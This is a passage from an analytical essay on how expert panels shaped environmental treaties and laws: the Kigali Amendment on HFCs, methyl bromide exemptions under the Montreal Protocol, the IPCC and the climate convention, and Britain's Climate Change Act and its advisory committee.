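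The parties also changed how they negotiated. Birmpili, then head of the secretariat, explains that they first listed governments' objections, including cost, patents and the safety of new refrigerants, and tried to resolve them before discussing any legal text. Professional mediators ran some of the workshops, where delegates could speak without committing their governments. In Dubai in November 2015, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016.

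By mid-2016 there were four proposals, and in July the parties asked the technology panel to compare them. Earth Negotiations Bulletin gives its estimates for developing countries:

| Proposal | Emissions avoided by 2050 (billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Cost to the treaty's fund (US$ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|
| North America | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
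| India | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

India's proposal would have avoided about a third as much as the North American one and cost nearly three times as much, probably because more factories would have adopted HFCs before having to convert. American delegates stressed the finding that early action was cheaper and more effective. Saudi Arabia and six other countries wanted a fuller estimate because the panel had counted the cost of converting factories but left out other costs, such as training. The panel acknowledged that HFC consumption was hard to forecast. When discussing a related report, it reminded delegates that they had often made important decisions with incomplete information and could revise them at the regular reviews.

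### Concessions in Kigali

The parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. Few governments still opposed an agreement outright, but many objected to the dates or terms.

The Gulf states argued that some substitutes worked poorly in extreme heat, while India and Pakistan wanted more time for their economies to grow. The parties put these countries, with Iran and Iraq, in a separate group that does not have to freeze its HFC consumption until 2028, four years after most developing countries. A country can also claim an exemption for some equipment if its peak monthly temperatures have averaged above 35°C for at least two months a year over ten years. The technology panel reviews every four years whether suitable alternatives have become available.

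Russia and Belarus objected that the treaty did not cover HFCs because they do not harm ozone. They and three Central Asian countries obtained smaller early reductions and a more generous baseline, the level from which the treaty measures cuts. On the last night Russia also asked to make contributions for HFC projects voluntary. The EU refused because many countries had made funding a condition of their agreement, and Russia settled for having its objection recorded. Indonesia and Thailand accepted a freeze in 2024, though they had wanted 2025. Latin American, African and island countries accepted a later date than they had wanted.

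Developing countries also secured help from the treaty's Multilateral Fund with a wide range of costs, including patents, lost profits from factory closures and compensation for displaced workers. A week before the agreement, 19 philanthropic institutions had promised US$53 million for energy-efficiency projects. Birmpili describes this money as assistance outside the negotiations.

Velders says he photographed one compromise proposal in a side room, received the figures for another by text message, and ran both through a model on his laptop. In the model, the two proposals had almost the same effect on warming over a century. He told a journalist from *Nature*, and he believes the resulting article opened the way to a deal that India's group could accept. Earth Negotiations Bulletin instead attributes the deal to pressure from more than 40 ministers, private meetings on the Friday morning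 and a small group that assembled the final package that evening. Velders's result may have made compromise easier, but the main evidence for this is his own account.

The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment early on 15 October. Most rich countries had to cut HFCs by 10 per cent from 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent cut by 2036. Most developing countries must reach an 80 per cent cut by 2045, and the group on a later schedule must reach 85 per cent by 2047.

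### The first ten years

The secretariat counted 173 ratifications among the 198 parties in July 2026, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) put the number at 176 by 18 November. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports in its final anniversary briefing that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets. In developing countries, production and consumption had begun to fall in 2023, a year before the first freeze. The Multilateral Fund has approved US$174.5 million for plans in 91 countries.

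This is a good start, but the first target was not very demanding for developing countries. Their baseline is their average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, which left many of them room to increase consumption. Even so, the Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, found that 14 of 122 countries had reported consumption above their baselines in 2023 or 2024 (EIA, 2025). One year of decline is also a short record for a treaty whose cuts continue into the 2040s. During negotiations in Kigali in November 2026, allAfrica reported the technology panel's estimate that developing countries will need US$1.23–1.69 billion from the fund for 2027–2029.

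The United States had pushed hard for the amendment but did not ratify it until 2022. By then it already had a domestic law to cut HFCs, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Donald Trump signed in December 2020. The Act orders the EPA to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 per cent by 2036, and it had the support of manufacturers and members of both parties. In autumn 2025, during Trump's second term, the EPA proposed to relax separate rules on HFCs in new equipment, which would give supermarkets, cold stores and some other users more time. The proposal did not change the overall cuts, which are set by the Act. Velders had predicted after the 2016 election that Trump could not reverse the phase-down because industry had already embraced it, and so far his prediction has largely held.

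### Methyl bromide

The same system worked much less well for methyl bromide, a toxic gas that farmers used to sterilise soil, especially for strawberries and tomatoes. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed to ban most uses in rich countries from 2005. The United States insisted on exemptions for "critical" uses, which governments could claim if a ban would cause "significant market disruption". The test for CFCs had been much stricter, since an exempt use had to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society.

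A technical options committee had to judge the claims about methyl bromide. Like the committees on CFCs, it included people from industry, but methyl bromide producers had no substitutes to sell, so they gained nothing by finding that alternatives worked. The committee argued about the alternatives for years. In 1998 it reported alternatives for 95 per cent of uses, while growers and manufacturers insisted that such estimates were too optimistic.

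In 2003 the committee declined to rule on whether countries' claims that they lacked alternatives to methyl bromide were valid, and the parties' annual meeting reached no agreement on exemptions. The United States warned that refusing them could "shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported the treaty. In March 2004 the parties held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal, the first in the treaty's history. By then the committee had recommended approving most of the exemptions. *Balancing Expertise* (2019) describes how a committee member protested by setting up a table outside the hall with vegetables, melons, pistachios and dates that farmers had grown without methyl bromide.

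The parties allowed 16,050 tonnes for 2005, including 9,500 for the United States, according to PAN North America, which campaigns against pesticides. Growers also had allies in Congress. At a U.S. House hearing on the exemptions, the presiding member called them an issue of "paramount importance" to constituents in southern California. Brian Gareau, a sociologist writing for E-International Relations, argues that the American government wanted to protect strawberry growers from foreign competition and defend the authority of American research against the treaty's experts. NGOs such as NRDC and Greenpeace objected, with little visible effect.

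The parties then reformed the committee. UNEP's *Status of discussions on the issues* (2004) lists its procedures, membership and conflicts of interest among the matters under review. Under new rules published by the Ozone Secretariat, the committee had to mark a claim "unable to assess" if a government had not supplied enough information, and to explain what was missing. Members now declare their interests in writing. *Institutionalizing Norms of Global Science Advice* (2019), the last chapter of the book that includes *Balancing Expertise*, asks whether the treaty would have survived if the committee had not changed its practices. The exemptions shrank, and in 2016 the parties approved them for only five countries, not including the United States. Methyl bromide remains exempt when used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment, as NAPPO, North America's plant protection organisation,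 notes.

CFC producers expected to profit from substitutes, and their engineers helped the panels find them. Methyl bromide producers had no such prospect and used their places on the committee to defend their product. Industry experts are therefore most useful to a panel when their employers can make money from the change.

### HFCs and methyl bromide under the four tests

No emergency preceded the Kigali Amendment. Delegates acted on projections for 2050 and 2100, without anything as alarming as the ozone hole, so the amendment passes the first test more clearly than the 1987 treaty did. It also binds the countries that ratify it, and the Multilateral Fund and the AIM Act support it.

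The amendment can be called durable because officials are still carrying it out after ten years and American HFC law has remained in force through two changes of president. However, rich countries still have to reach a 70 per cent cut in 2029, and India's group has not yet reached its first limit. The methyl bromide ban was also binding, but it took effect in the United States about a decade late.

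The link between expert advice and the amendment is fairly well documented. The records include a dated request to the technology panel, estimates that delegates argued over, and a final text that gives the panel a continuing role. However, the amendment's dates and percentages came from bargaining, and fear that failure would damage the 2015 Paris climate agreement gave some ministers in Kigali another reason to agree. For methyl bromide, the documents show that experts supplied the evidence for a ban and governments then wrote an exemption that let them disregard much of that evidence.

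## The IPCC and the climate treaty: a scientific panel answerable to governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research on climate change for its member governments. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, founded it in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol. Its first report came out in 1990, and in 1992 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Some of the people who worked on the ozone treaty, including Tolba and Benedick, were also involved in the climate panel, yet governments have accepted much weaker obligations on climate than on ozone.

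### Villach and the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

In October 1985 UNEP, the WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation, hosted a meeting of scientists from several countries in Villach, Austria. The scientists agreed that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world would warm more than it ever had in human history. According to the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, they also warned that people could no longer assume a stable climate when making investments. They suggested setting up a small task force, which might lead to a global convention.

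Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, argues that the climate science presented at Villach was at least as strong as the ozone science behind the Vienna Convention, signed seven months earlier. He thinks no climate convention followed because of politics. Cutting emissions would mean rebuilding the energy supply of almost every economy, and no group of influential governments was asking for that. The scientists at Villach came mostly from rich countries and spoke only for themselves.

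The task force became the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, set up in July 1986. Benedick later described its six members as "largely self-selected", although each of the three sponsors had nominated two of them. The group did not have to report to any government or to its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who sat on it, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

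A private foundation paid for two workshops in the group's name in 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. A campaign scientist writing for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) thought the group's main accomplishment was perhaps lending the workshops its official backing. Agrawala is more critical of the proposal, arguing that the scientific basis for one worldwide limit was weak and that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement that scientists had no special qualification to make.

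### Why governments wanted their own panel

After Villach, Tolba wrote to Shultz at the State Department, urging the United States to act. Federal agencies discussed the letter in 1986 and disagreed. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not written it. The department also had a rival assessment under way, which competed for some of the same scientists. The EPA and the State Department were open to a convention, while the White House considered the evidence inconclusive and action expensive.

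They compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get its official experts, the White House would get more time, and supporters of a convention would get other governments involved. The WMO's Executive Council adopted the idea in early June 1987, and the new panel first met in November 1988, with Bolin in the chair.

Benedick says he recommended such a body in the summer of 1987, modeled on the ozone assessments. By Agrawala's dates, the WMO had probably already agreed to it, so Benedick was at most supporting a plan that was well advanced. He reports that some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. For the same reason, environmental groups feared that politics would distort the assessments. Benedick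 thought most scientists would resist political pressure.

Other accounts agree that control was a motive. Pearce and Mahony (2023) write that several parts of the American government wanted oversight of such consequential research. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* adds that the administration feared further strong statements from independent scientists, like the Toronto conference's call for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. That conference took place in June 1988, a year after the WMO's decision, so it cannot have been the original reason. The United States and the WMO also reportedly wanted to stop Tolba from dominating climate policy as he had dominated ozone policy.

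There was also a better argument for involving governments. Bolin told a colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part.

### Hansen's testimony

James Hansen testified to a Senate committee about global warming in November 1987, but few people noticed. His better-known testimony came on 23 June 1988, during one of the country's worst droughts since the 1930s, when the temperature in Washington was about 37°C. Senator Wirth later said that he had looked for a hot day for the hearing. He also said that his staff had left the windows open overnight so that the air conditioning would not keep the room cool, but he later retracted that claim.

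Hansen claimed that the world was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and that it was already making summer heatwaves more likely. He was 99 per cent confident that the warming was a real trend, although many people took that figure to refer to the cause. He did not blame the greenhouse effect for that summer's drought.

The *New York Times* put the testimony on its front page the next day. Wirth and others introduced bills to cut carbon dioxide emissions, and George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". None of the bills passed. In 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which paid for research and required regular national assessments but did not limit emissions.

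Hansen therefore made climate change a national political issue in the United States, though the weather contributed a good deal. The difference between the two hearings is good evidence of the weather's effect, but his claims were also stronger the second time. He did not start the international process, and Agrawala thinks the events of that summer could at most have increased interest in the new panel. Franz, in *The Development of an International Agenda*, likewise treats the American weather as one of several causes of the attention climate received by 1988, along with the ozone treaty and the people who had been pressing for action since Villach.

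Benedick believes the publicity did some harm. He says some environmental groups exaggerated the danger after that summer, which provoked industry and left the public apathetic when the predicted damage did not soon appear. But fossil-fuel companies had strong reasons to oppose limits whatever the campaigners said. According to Agrawala, their lobbyists entered the IPCC process between 1990 and 1992, when governments were negotiating a treaty.

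### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its member governments decide in a plenary meeting what a report will cover and when it is due. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses the authors based on their expertise and the need for a mix of disciplines, regions and institutions. Authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it.

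IPCC authors summarise published research and send a draft to other experts for review. A second draft goes to those experts and to all member governments. For one part of the 1995 report, about 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round, with 20 to 60 reviewing each chapter. Bommasani (2025) proposes the IPCC as a model for AI researchers in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, and notes that IPCC authors do not vote. When they cannot agree, they can describe the competing interpretations and use standard terms for how likely each finding is.

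Finally, government delegates must approve every line of each working group's summary for policymakers by consensus. The much longer underlying chapters do not go through this process.

These rules developed gradually. For the 1990 report, each group could largely choose its own form of review, and the group on policy responses had no peer review requirement. The IPCC adopted formal rules in 1993. By then, industry lobbyists had begun to attack its work, and negotiators needed reports that governments would accept.

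Agrawala, who had worked on the 1995 report, found several weaknesses in the reviews. American industry groups sent in identical comments from individuals, from organisations and through the US government, which made a minority view look more common than it was. Reviewers who agreed with a passage seldom said so. Authors could also ignore criticism. In one chapter of the 1995 report, they valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. In July 1995, delegates refused to approve the report from the group responsible for that chapter, the first such refusal in the IPCC's history.

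### What government approval gains and costs

The main gain is that governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. The number of countries attending from outside the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, also grew from 14 at the first plenary in 1988 to 98 in 1995. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 treaty, told Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental form had educated many officials and made them more ready to negotiate.

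The drawback is that delegates bargain over what to emphasise. Island states want stronger warnings, and oil producers want more about uncertainty and about gases other than carbon dioxide. Developing countries point to past emissions, most of which came from rich countries, while rich countries point to future emissions, most of which they expect to come from other countries. A British diplomat described the 1990 approval session ending at four in the morning, a day late, with most delegates crowded around the podium and shouting at each other. Because approval requires consensus, one or two governments can delay or weaken a summary.

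Agrawala concedes that the IPCC's summaries are vaguer than the statements from Bellagio and Toronto, but he considers them easier to defend scientifically. He suggests letting a large majority approve a summary, so that one or two states could no longer block it. That would probably make the summaries more precise, but the governments that lost the vote would be free to reject them.

### The 1992 climate treaty

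The IPCC influenced the treaty partly by giving governments a place to begin negotiating. From 1988 to 1990, its third working group, under an American chairman, discussed legal measures and possible elements of a convention. The United Nations then set up a separate negotiating committee. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book edited by De Pryck and Hulme, suggests that holding these discussions in the third group kept political arguments away from the scientists in the other two. The United States reportedly used its position to argue that more action was not urgently needed.

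The 1990 report and a 1992 supplement gave the negotiators a common account of the science but did not settle what governments should do. The United States wanted a general framework like the Vienna Convention, while European governments wanted targets and dates like those of the Montreal Protocol. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history of the negotiations, says the Americans rejected binding targets largely because of projected economic costs. They would accept non-binding targets, and measures that were worth taking for other reasons.

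The final text committed countries to the aim of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without saying how much warming that meant. It created annual conferences and a duty to report emissions, but set no binding limits. Governments added binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The United States never ratified the protocol, and developing countries had no targets. The American Institute of Physics calls the outcome "wholly insufficient" in its history of climate science.

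### The report on 1.5°C

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target. Governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, a goal that island states had fought for. They then asked the IPCC what 1.5°C would require, so in this case the political goal came before the scientific report.

The IPCC answered in October 2018 that meeting the goal with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *intergovernmental panel on climate change* ranks this report as the most influential of the three special reports the IPCC issued in those years. Many governments later adopted 2050 as their own net-zero date, and the report is the most likely source of that date.

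Government delegates approved the report's summary line by line in October. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the annual climate conference "welcome" the report. A government can evidently accept the wording of an IPCC summary and still refuse to endorse it as a basis for policy.

### Why obligations on climate are weaker than on ozone

Both treaties drew on large international assessments, so the use of expert panels does not explain the difference between them. Grundmann points instead to the problems themselves. A handful of companies made most CFCs, whereas greenhouse gases come from energy, transport, farming, housing and manufacturing in every country. Many more industries and governments therefore have a reason to resist controls, and no single product can replace fossil fuels in all their uses.

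He also uses a distinction that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973. A tame problem, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, has a clear solution that people can recognize when they reach it. A wicked problem, such as crime or poverty, has no agreed test of success, and governments can manage it but never solve it. Grundmann calls ozone depletion tame, because governments had to choose between regulating certain chemicals and waiting, and success meant returning atmospheric chlorine to its earlier level. He considers climate change wicked and lists twelve responses to it, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegan diets and the abolition of capitalism. Many of these contradict each other, and no scientific committee could settle the choice among them.

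The contrast is useful but a little too simple. Ozone depletion looked less tame in 1986, when substitutes were still expensive, and so did methyl bromide later. A problem's tameness seems to depend partly on the cost of alternatives, which can change. Grundmann recommends splitting climate change into smaller problems, such as cement, steel or electricity, for which governments can measure progress.

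Defenders of the IPCC can argue, mostly fairly, that it should not be blamed for weak treaties, because its job was to inform governments and keep climate change on their agenda. Grundmann agrees that it succeeded in agenda-setting, and the IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. However, its original task did include policy responses and elements of a convention, and governments took the negotiations away from it only in 1990. Climate change had also reached the agenda before the IPCC's first report, through the Villach and Toronto conferences and Hansen's testimony. The IPCC's achievement was to keep it there for more than three decades and to involve governments that had previously ignored the issue.

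### The IPCC and the treaty in 2026

Since 2024 governments have been unable to agree when the IPCC should publish its seventh set of reports. Most of the argument is about the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the strongest supporters of publishing the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake. Pacific island delegates want them sooner.

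Waiting has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which would leave them less than three years. The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and under all four timetables delegates discussed, only the report on physical science would be ready by then. But IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned that governments must decide by the end of 2026 if all three reports were to appear in time for the final conference. The Addis Ababa meeting broke up without a budget and, for the sixth time in a row, without a decision.

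At an online session in early December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable for the seventh assessment report (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's press release said its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session describes the budget as partial and quotes a negotiator from Chad as saying that fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part.

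In January 2026 Donald Trump announced that the United States, which did more than any other government to create the IPCC, would leave it. The American exit from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January, and its exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). In October UNEP projected that the world would warm by another 1.2°C even if every country kept its promises. That is about 0.1°C more than it had projected a year earlier, and Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) reports that the American withdrawal was one cause.

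### The climate measures under the four tests

The WMO agreed to create the IPCC a year before the drought of 1988, so the decision was clearly not a response to that crisis. The panel has also been durable. Governments have funded it for 38 years, through many changes of leadership, though its budget is now secure for only one year. The documents trace its origins from the Villach report through Tolba's letter to the American proposal and the WMO's resolution. They also show that some officials who supported the panel wanted to delay the action that Villach's scientists had hoped for.

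No climate emergency forced governments to sign the 1992 convention either. Its binding duties are mainly to report and to keep meeting, and the targets that countries set under the Paris Agreement are voluntary. The convention has lasted more than thirty years and will probably survive the American departure, as the Paris Agreement did during Trump's first term. Expert advice clearly contributed to the convention. Ripert's testimony is the most direct evidence of this, although he was not a neutral witness because he had also chaired an IPCC committee. The convention lacks binding limits on emissions more because of American cost estimates than because of anything in the IPCC's report.

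## Britain's Climate Change Act and its statutory committee

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 commits the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by a set amount by 2050 and to stay within a series of five-year limits until then. The 1992 climate convention contained no such obligation. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee, a statutory adviser that recommends the limits and reports to Parliament on the government's progress. More than 40 countries now have climate advisory bodies, and Britain's is the oldest of its kind.

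### The Big Ask

In 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing advisory body, called for a 60 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The Labour government adopted the target in 2003, before Britain had a climate law. Emissions had fallen during the 1990s, largely because gas-fired power stations replaced coal-fired ones, but then they levelled off. The government seemed likely to miss its goal of a 20 per cent cut by 2010. Ministers were also wary of climate policy after protests over fuel prices left petrol stations across the country without fuel in September 2000.

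The idea of a law came from two campaigners at Friends of the Earth, an environmental NGO. Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, trace it to a conversation between Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams in a stairwell at the group's London office in late 2004. Worthington, who tracked the annual emissions figures, objected to single-year targets because a government could let emissions vary for a decade, meet the target once and then let them rise again. She wanted a limit on total emissions over each five-year period, which she called a carbon budget, as in the Kyoto Protocol.

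Williams wrote a two-page draft bill that required emissions cuts of 3 per cent a year and docked ministers' pay for repeated failure. It did not specify how to make them. Friends of the Earth even avoided ruling out nuclear power, because an argument about it would have distracted from the campaign.

Three backbench MPs, one from each main party, introduced the bill on 7 April 2005, according to Friends of the Earth. The group launched its public campaign, the Big Ask, in May with Thom Yorke of the band Radiohead. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, rejected the need for a new law. Greenpeace also rejected the idea at first, and two other large NGOs preferred to wait, so Friends of the Earth went ahead alone and closed many of its other campaigns.

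Its local groups concentrated on individual MPs. About 200 postcards from constituents seemed enough to persuade an MP to sign a parliamentary motion in favour of the bill, so the groups tried to send that many in as many constituencies as possible. Constituents personally lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs. By November 2006, 412 MPs had signed, 64 per cent of the House of Commons, including a majority in every party.

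### Party competition and the Stern Review

David Cameron became leader of the Conservative Party in December 2005 and used the environment to improve the party's image. On 1 September 2006 he appeared with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. David Miliband, Beckett's successor, had not been keen on the idea, but he said privately that Labour could not be the only party against it. Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate.

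The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the Treasury, came out on 30 October. It put the cost of action at about 1 per cent of global GDP and the cost of unchecked climate change at between 5 and 20 per cent. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) treats the review as one of the law's origins, but Miliband had made his announcement more than two weeks before the review came out. Tony Blair, the prime minister, was still avoiding a firm commitment on 25 October, so the review may have helped to persuade the government, which confirmed the bill on 15 November.

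Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, gives Cameron more credit. She told Carbon Brief that his enthusiasm was the reason Miliband could persuade Gordon Brown, then a sceptical chancellor, to accept legally binding targets.

Carter and Childs consider the campaign critical, but Mike Childs helped to run it. Miliband publicly credited Friends of the Earth at the time, however, and his adviser later confirmed that view in an interview. The group had used the same constituency lobbying for earlier bills on home energy and road traffic and achieved much less. From 2008 its sister groups in seven European countries lobbied for similar laws, but the financial crisis had pushed climate change down the agenda, and party-list elections made it harder to pressure individual members. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups supported a climate bill, but the government withdrew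 it just before the 2010 election. The lobbying method was evidently not enough by itself. In Britain the rivalry between the parties was probably decisive, and Friends of the Earth encouraged it and had a proposal ready.

### What experts added to the bill

The government published its draft bill in March 2007, with a target of cutting emissions by 60 per cent and five-year carbon budgets. Miliband had by then recruited Worthington to the team drafting it. Friends of the Earth still wanted binding annual targets, which Miliband called "silly" because one cold winter could cause a government to miss them. Worthington also thought the demand distracted from the aim of reducing emissions steadily.

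The independent committee came from a model bill that Cameron published in October 2006. He wanted the committee to have executive powers and be able to adjust the targets itself, but Labour ministers kept that decision for the government.

In September 2007 Brown, by then prime minister, asked the new committee whether 60 per cent was enough. The committee did not yet exist in law and was working in "shadow" form under Lord Turner. In October 2008 it recommended cutting all greenhouse gases by at least 80 per cent. A total of 115 MPs signed a motion welcoming the advice and calling for the bill to include aviation and shipping (UK Parliament, 2008). Ed Miliband, David's brother and the first energy and climate secretary, accepted the 80 per cent target that month. This is the clearest effect of expert advice on the bill's text, although NGOs had been demanding the same figure since the draft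 appeared and more than 80 Labour MPs had joined them in June. Carter and Childs also count aviation and shipping as a victory, but the first five carbon budgets left out international flights and shipping, making only some allowance for them.

On 28 October 2008 the House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3. Carbon Brief gives 465 to 5, probably because it includes the tellers, the MPs who count the votes.

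### How the Act works

The law sets up a repeating process:

1. The committee recommends a carbon budget. UK Government (2013) lists some of the matters it must consider, including fuel poverty, energy supplies and differences between the four nations.
2. Ministers propose a budget to Parliament, taking the advice into account.
3. Parliament votes on it, about 12 years before the period begins.
4. The government prepares policies capable of meeting the budget and explains how they will do so.
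5. The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress and recommends further policies.
6. The government must reply to the report, but it does not have to accept the recommendations.

Ministers appoint the committee's members, most of whom are technical experts, and government departments pay for a staff of about 30. It takes much of its climate science from the IPCC. Its designers had central banks in mind, since governments had already asked independent experts to take a longer view of inflation than politicians might. Unlike the Bank of England's monetary committee, which sets interest rates, the climate committee can only advise.

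It therefore relies on political embarrassment and the risk that someone will take the government to court. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the government's plan for the sixth carbon budget unlawful because it did not explain in enough detail how it would meet the target. In May 2024 the court ruled against the revised plan too. The government had to produce another plan, but ministers could still choose the policies in it.

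Parliament has usually followed the committee's advice on targets. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2018), in *The role of independent bodies in climate governance*, compared the main recommendations with what Parliament decided:

| Decision | Committee's advice | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 target (2008) | Cut of at least 80% from 1990 levels | Adopted it |
| First three budgets (2009) | 34% by 2020, or 42% after a global deal | Adopted 34%; no global deal followed |
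| Fourth budget (2011) | 50% by 2025, and tighter earlier budgets | Adopted 50%, subject to review; left earlier budgets alone |
| Review of fourth budget (2014) | No change | Kept the budget |
| Fifth budget (2016) | 57% by 2030, including international shipping | Adopted 57% without shipping |

### How often politicians cite the committee

In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) collected every mention of the committee in parliamentary proceedings from 2008 to 2018. In their 2018 report on the same period, they counted 856 mentions in 379 sittings. Between 2010 and 2017, members of both Houses mentioned the committee almost five times as often as the IPCC. Mentions of the committee rose from about 7 to 13 per cent of mentions of climate change over those years.

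All the main parties cited the committee, but Labour MPs made about 60 per cent of the mentions in the Commons and Conservatives just under 25 per cent. Labour was in opposition for most of the period, and opposition politicians found the committee's analysis useful for criticising ministers. In the carbon budget debates, everyone who cited the committee in a direct call for action wanted more ambitious policy. No prime minister mentioned the committee.

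The 2021 paper concludes that the committee acted mainly as a knowledge broker, providing information that politicians trusted, and finds little evidence that governments used it to justify decisions they had already made. But Sam Fankhauser, who co-wrote the paper, had been a member of the committee, and a count of mentions measures attention rather than influence.

### How often the government accepts its advice

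Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, tested the committee's influence more directly. They found government responses to 592 of the roughly 700 recommendations in the committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020. They classified each response as accepting, rejecting or non-committal, then used regression analysis to see which features of a recommendation were associated with acceptance.

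The government accepted 23 per cent of the committee's 592 recommendations. According to Harriet Dudley's thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (2023), it fully accepted 5 of the 484 on cutting emissions and 7 of the 108 on adapting to climate change. Those 12 are 2 per cent of all the recommendations and about 9 per cent of those the government accepted. The paper's abstract is misleading because its wording implies that "only 2%" of the accepted recommendations were accepted in full.

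The share of emissions advice that the government accepted also fell, from 43 per cent in 2009–2011 to 18 per cent in 2012–2020. In 2019 it accepted one of 48 recommendations. A founding member of the committee told Dudley that the early years were a "honeymoon period". Later reports dealt less with power stations and more with buildings and industry, where policies affect households and jobs directly.

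These figures depend on how the researchers classified the replies. They counted a response as a partial rejection if the government claimed that existing policy already covered the point, which may sometimes have been true. Only 17 of the 226 rejections of advice on emissions were outright, such as the 2012 refusal to enforce the motorway speed limit more strictly to cut carbon emissions. But some partial acceptances owed little to the committee. In 2013, for example, ministers agreed with the general aim of a recommendation on fuel poverty but cited a different review as the reason for their policy.

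*When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from the British climate research centre CAST, found that recommendations on emissions were more than four times as likely to be accepted if they covered several sectors rather than one. Recommendations on adaptation were nearly five times as likely to be accepted if they had been made before. The briefing therefore advises committees to persist. But the result for repetition is based on only 29 accepted recommendations, and a committee may be more likely to repeat advice when it senses that ministers are becoming more willing to accept it.

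Dudley also interviewed 36 people, including officials and committee staff. One senior official thought the recommendations had "little or no direct effect" on the government's ambition, but that press coverage of them could slowly change what other people would support. Committee staff said that officials resisted the committee's advice on heat pumps for years and then began to take it seriously. Another official said that agreeing an overall target was much easier than agreeing specific policies. This probably explains why Parliament adopts the budgets while ministers turn down most of the measures for meeting them.

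### Whether accepted advice is carried out

The government can accept a recommendation without implementing it, and Dudley and colleagues did not measure implementation. In 2019 the committee asked the government to build adaptation into its new environmental payments for farmers, and the government partly agreed. Four years later Baroness Brown, who chaired the committee's work on adaptation, told Dudley that the right words had appeared without the policy measures.

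Averchenkova and colleagues (2018) call the committee instrumental in the 2013 reform of the electricity market. By 2018 Britain's emissions were more than 40 per cent below their 1990 level, and the country had comfortably met its first two carbon budgets. However, emissions had begun falling well before the Act, though they fell faster after it. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, found "considerable uncertainty" about how much policy had contributed to the fall (cited in Hewson, *Hot Air*, 2021).

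### The end of the consensus

In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened the 2050 target from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero, which means Britain must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The committee, which she had asked for advice, had called the goal "necessary, feasible and cost-effective". The sixth carbon budget, which the Conservatives passed in 2021, required a 78 per cent cut by 2035.

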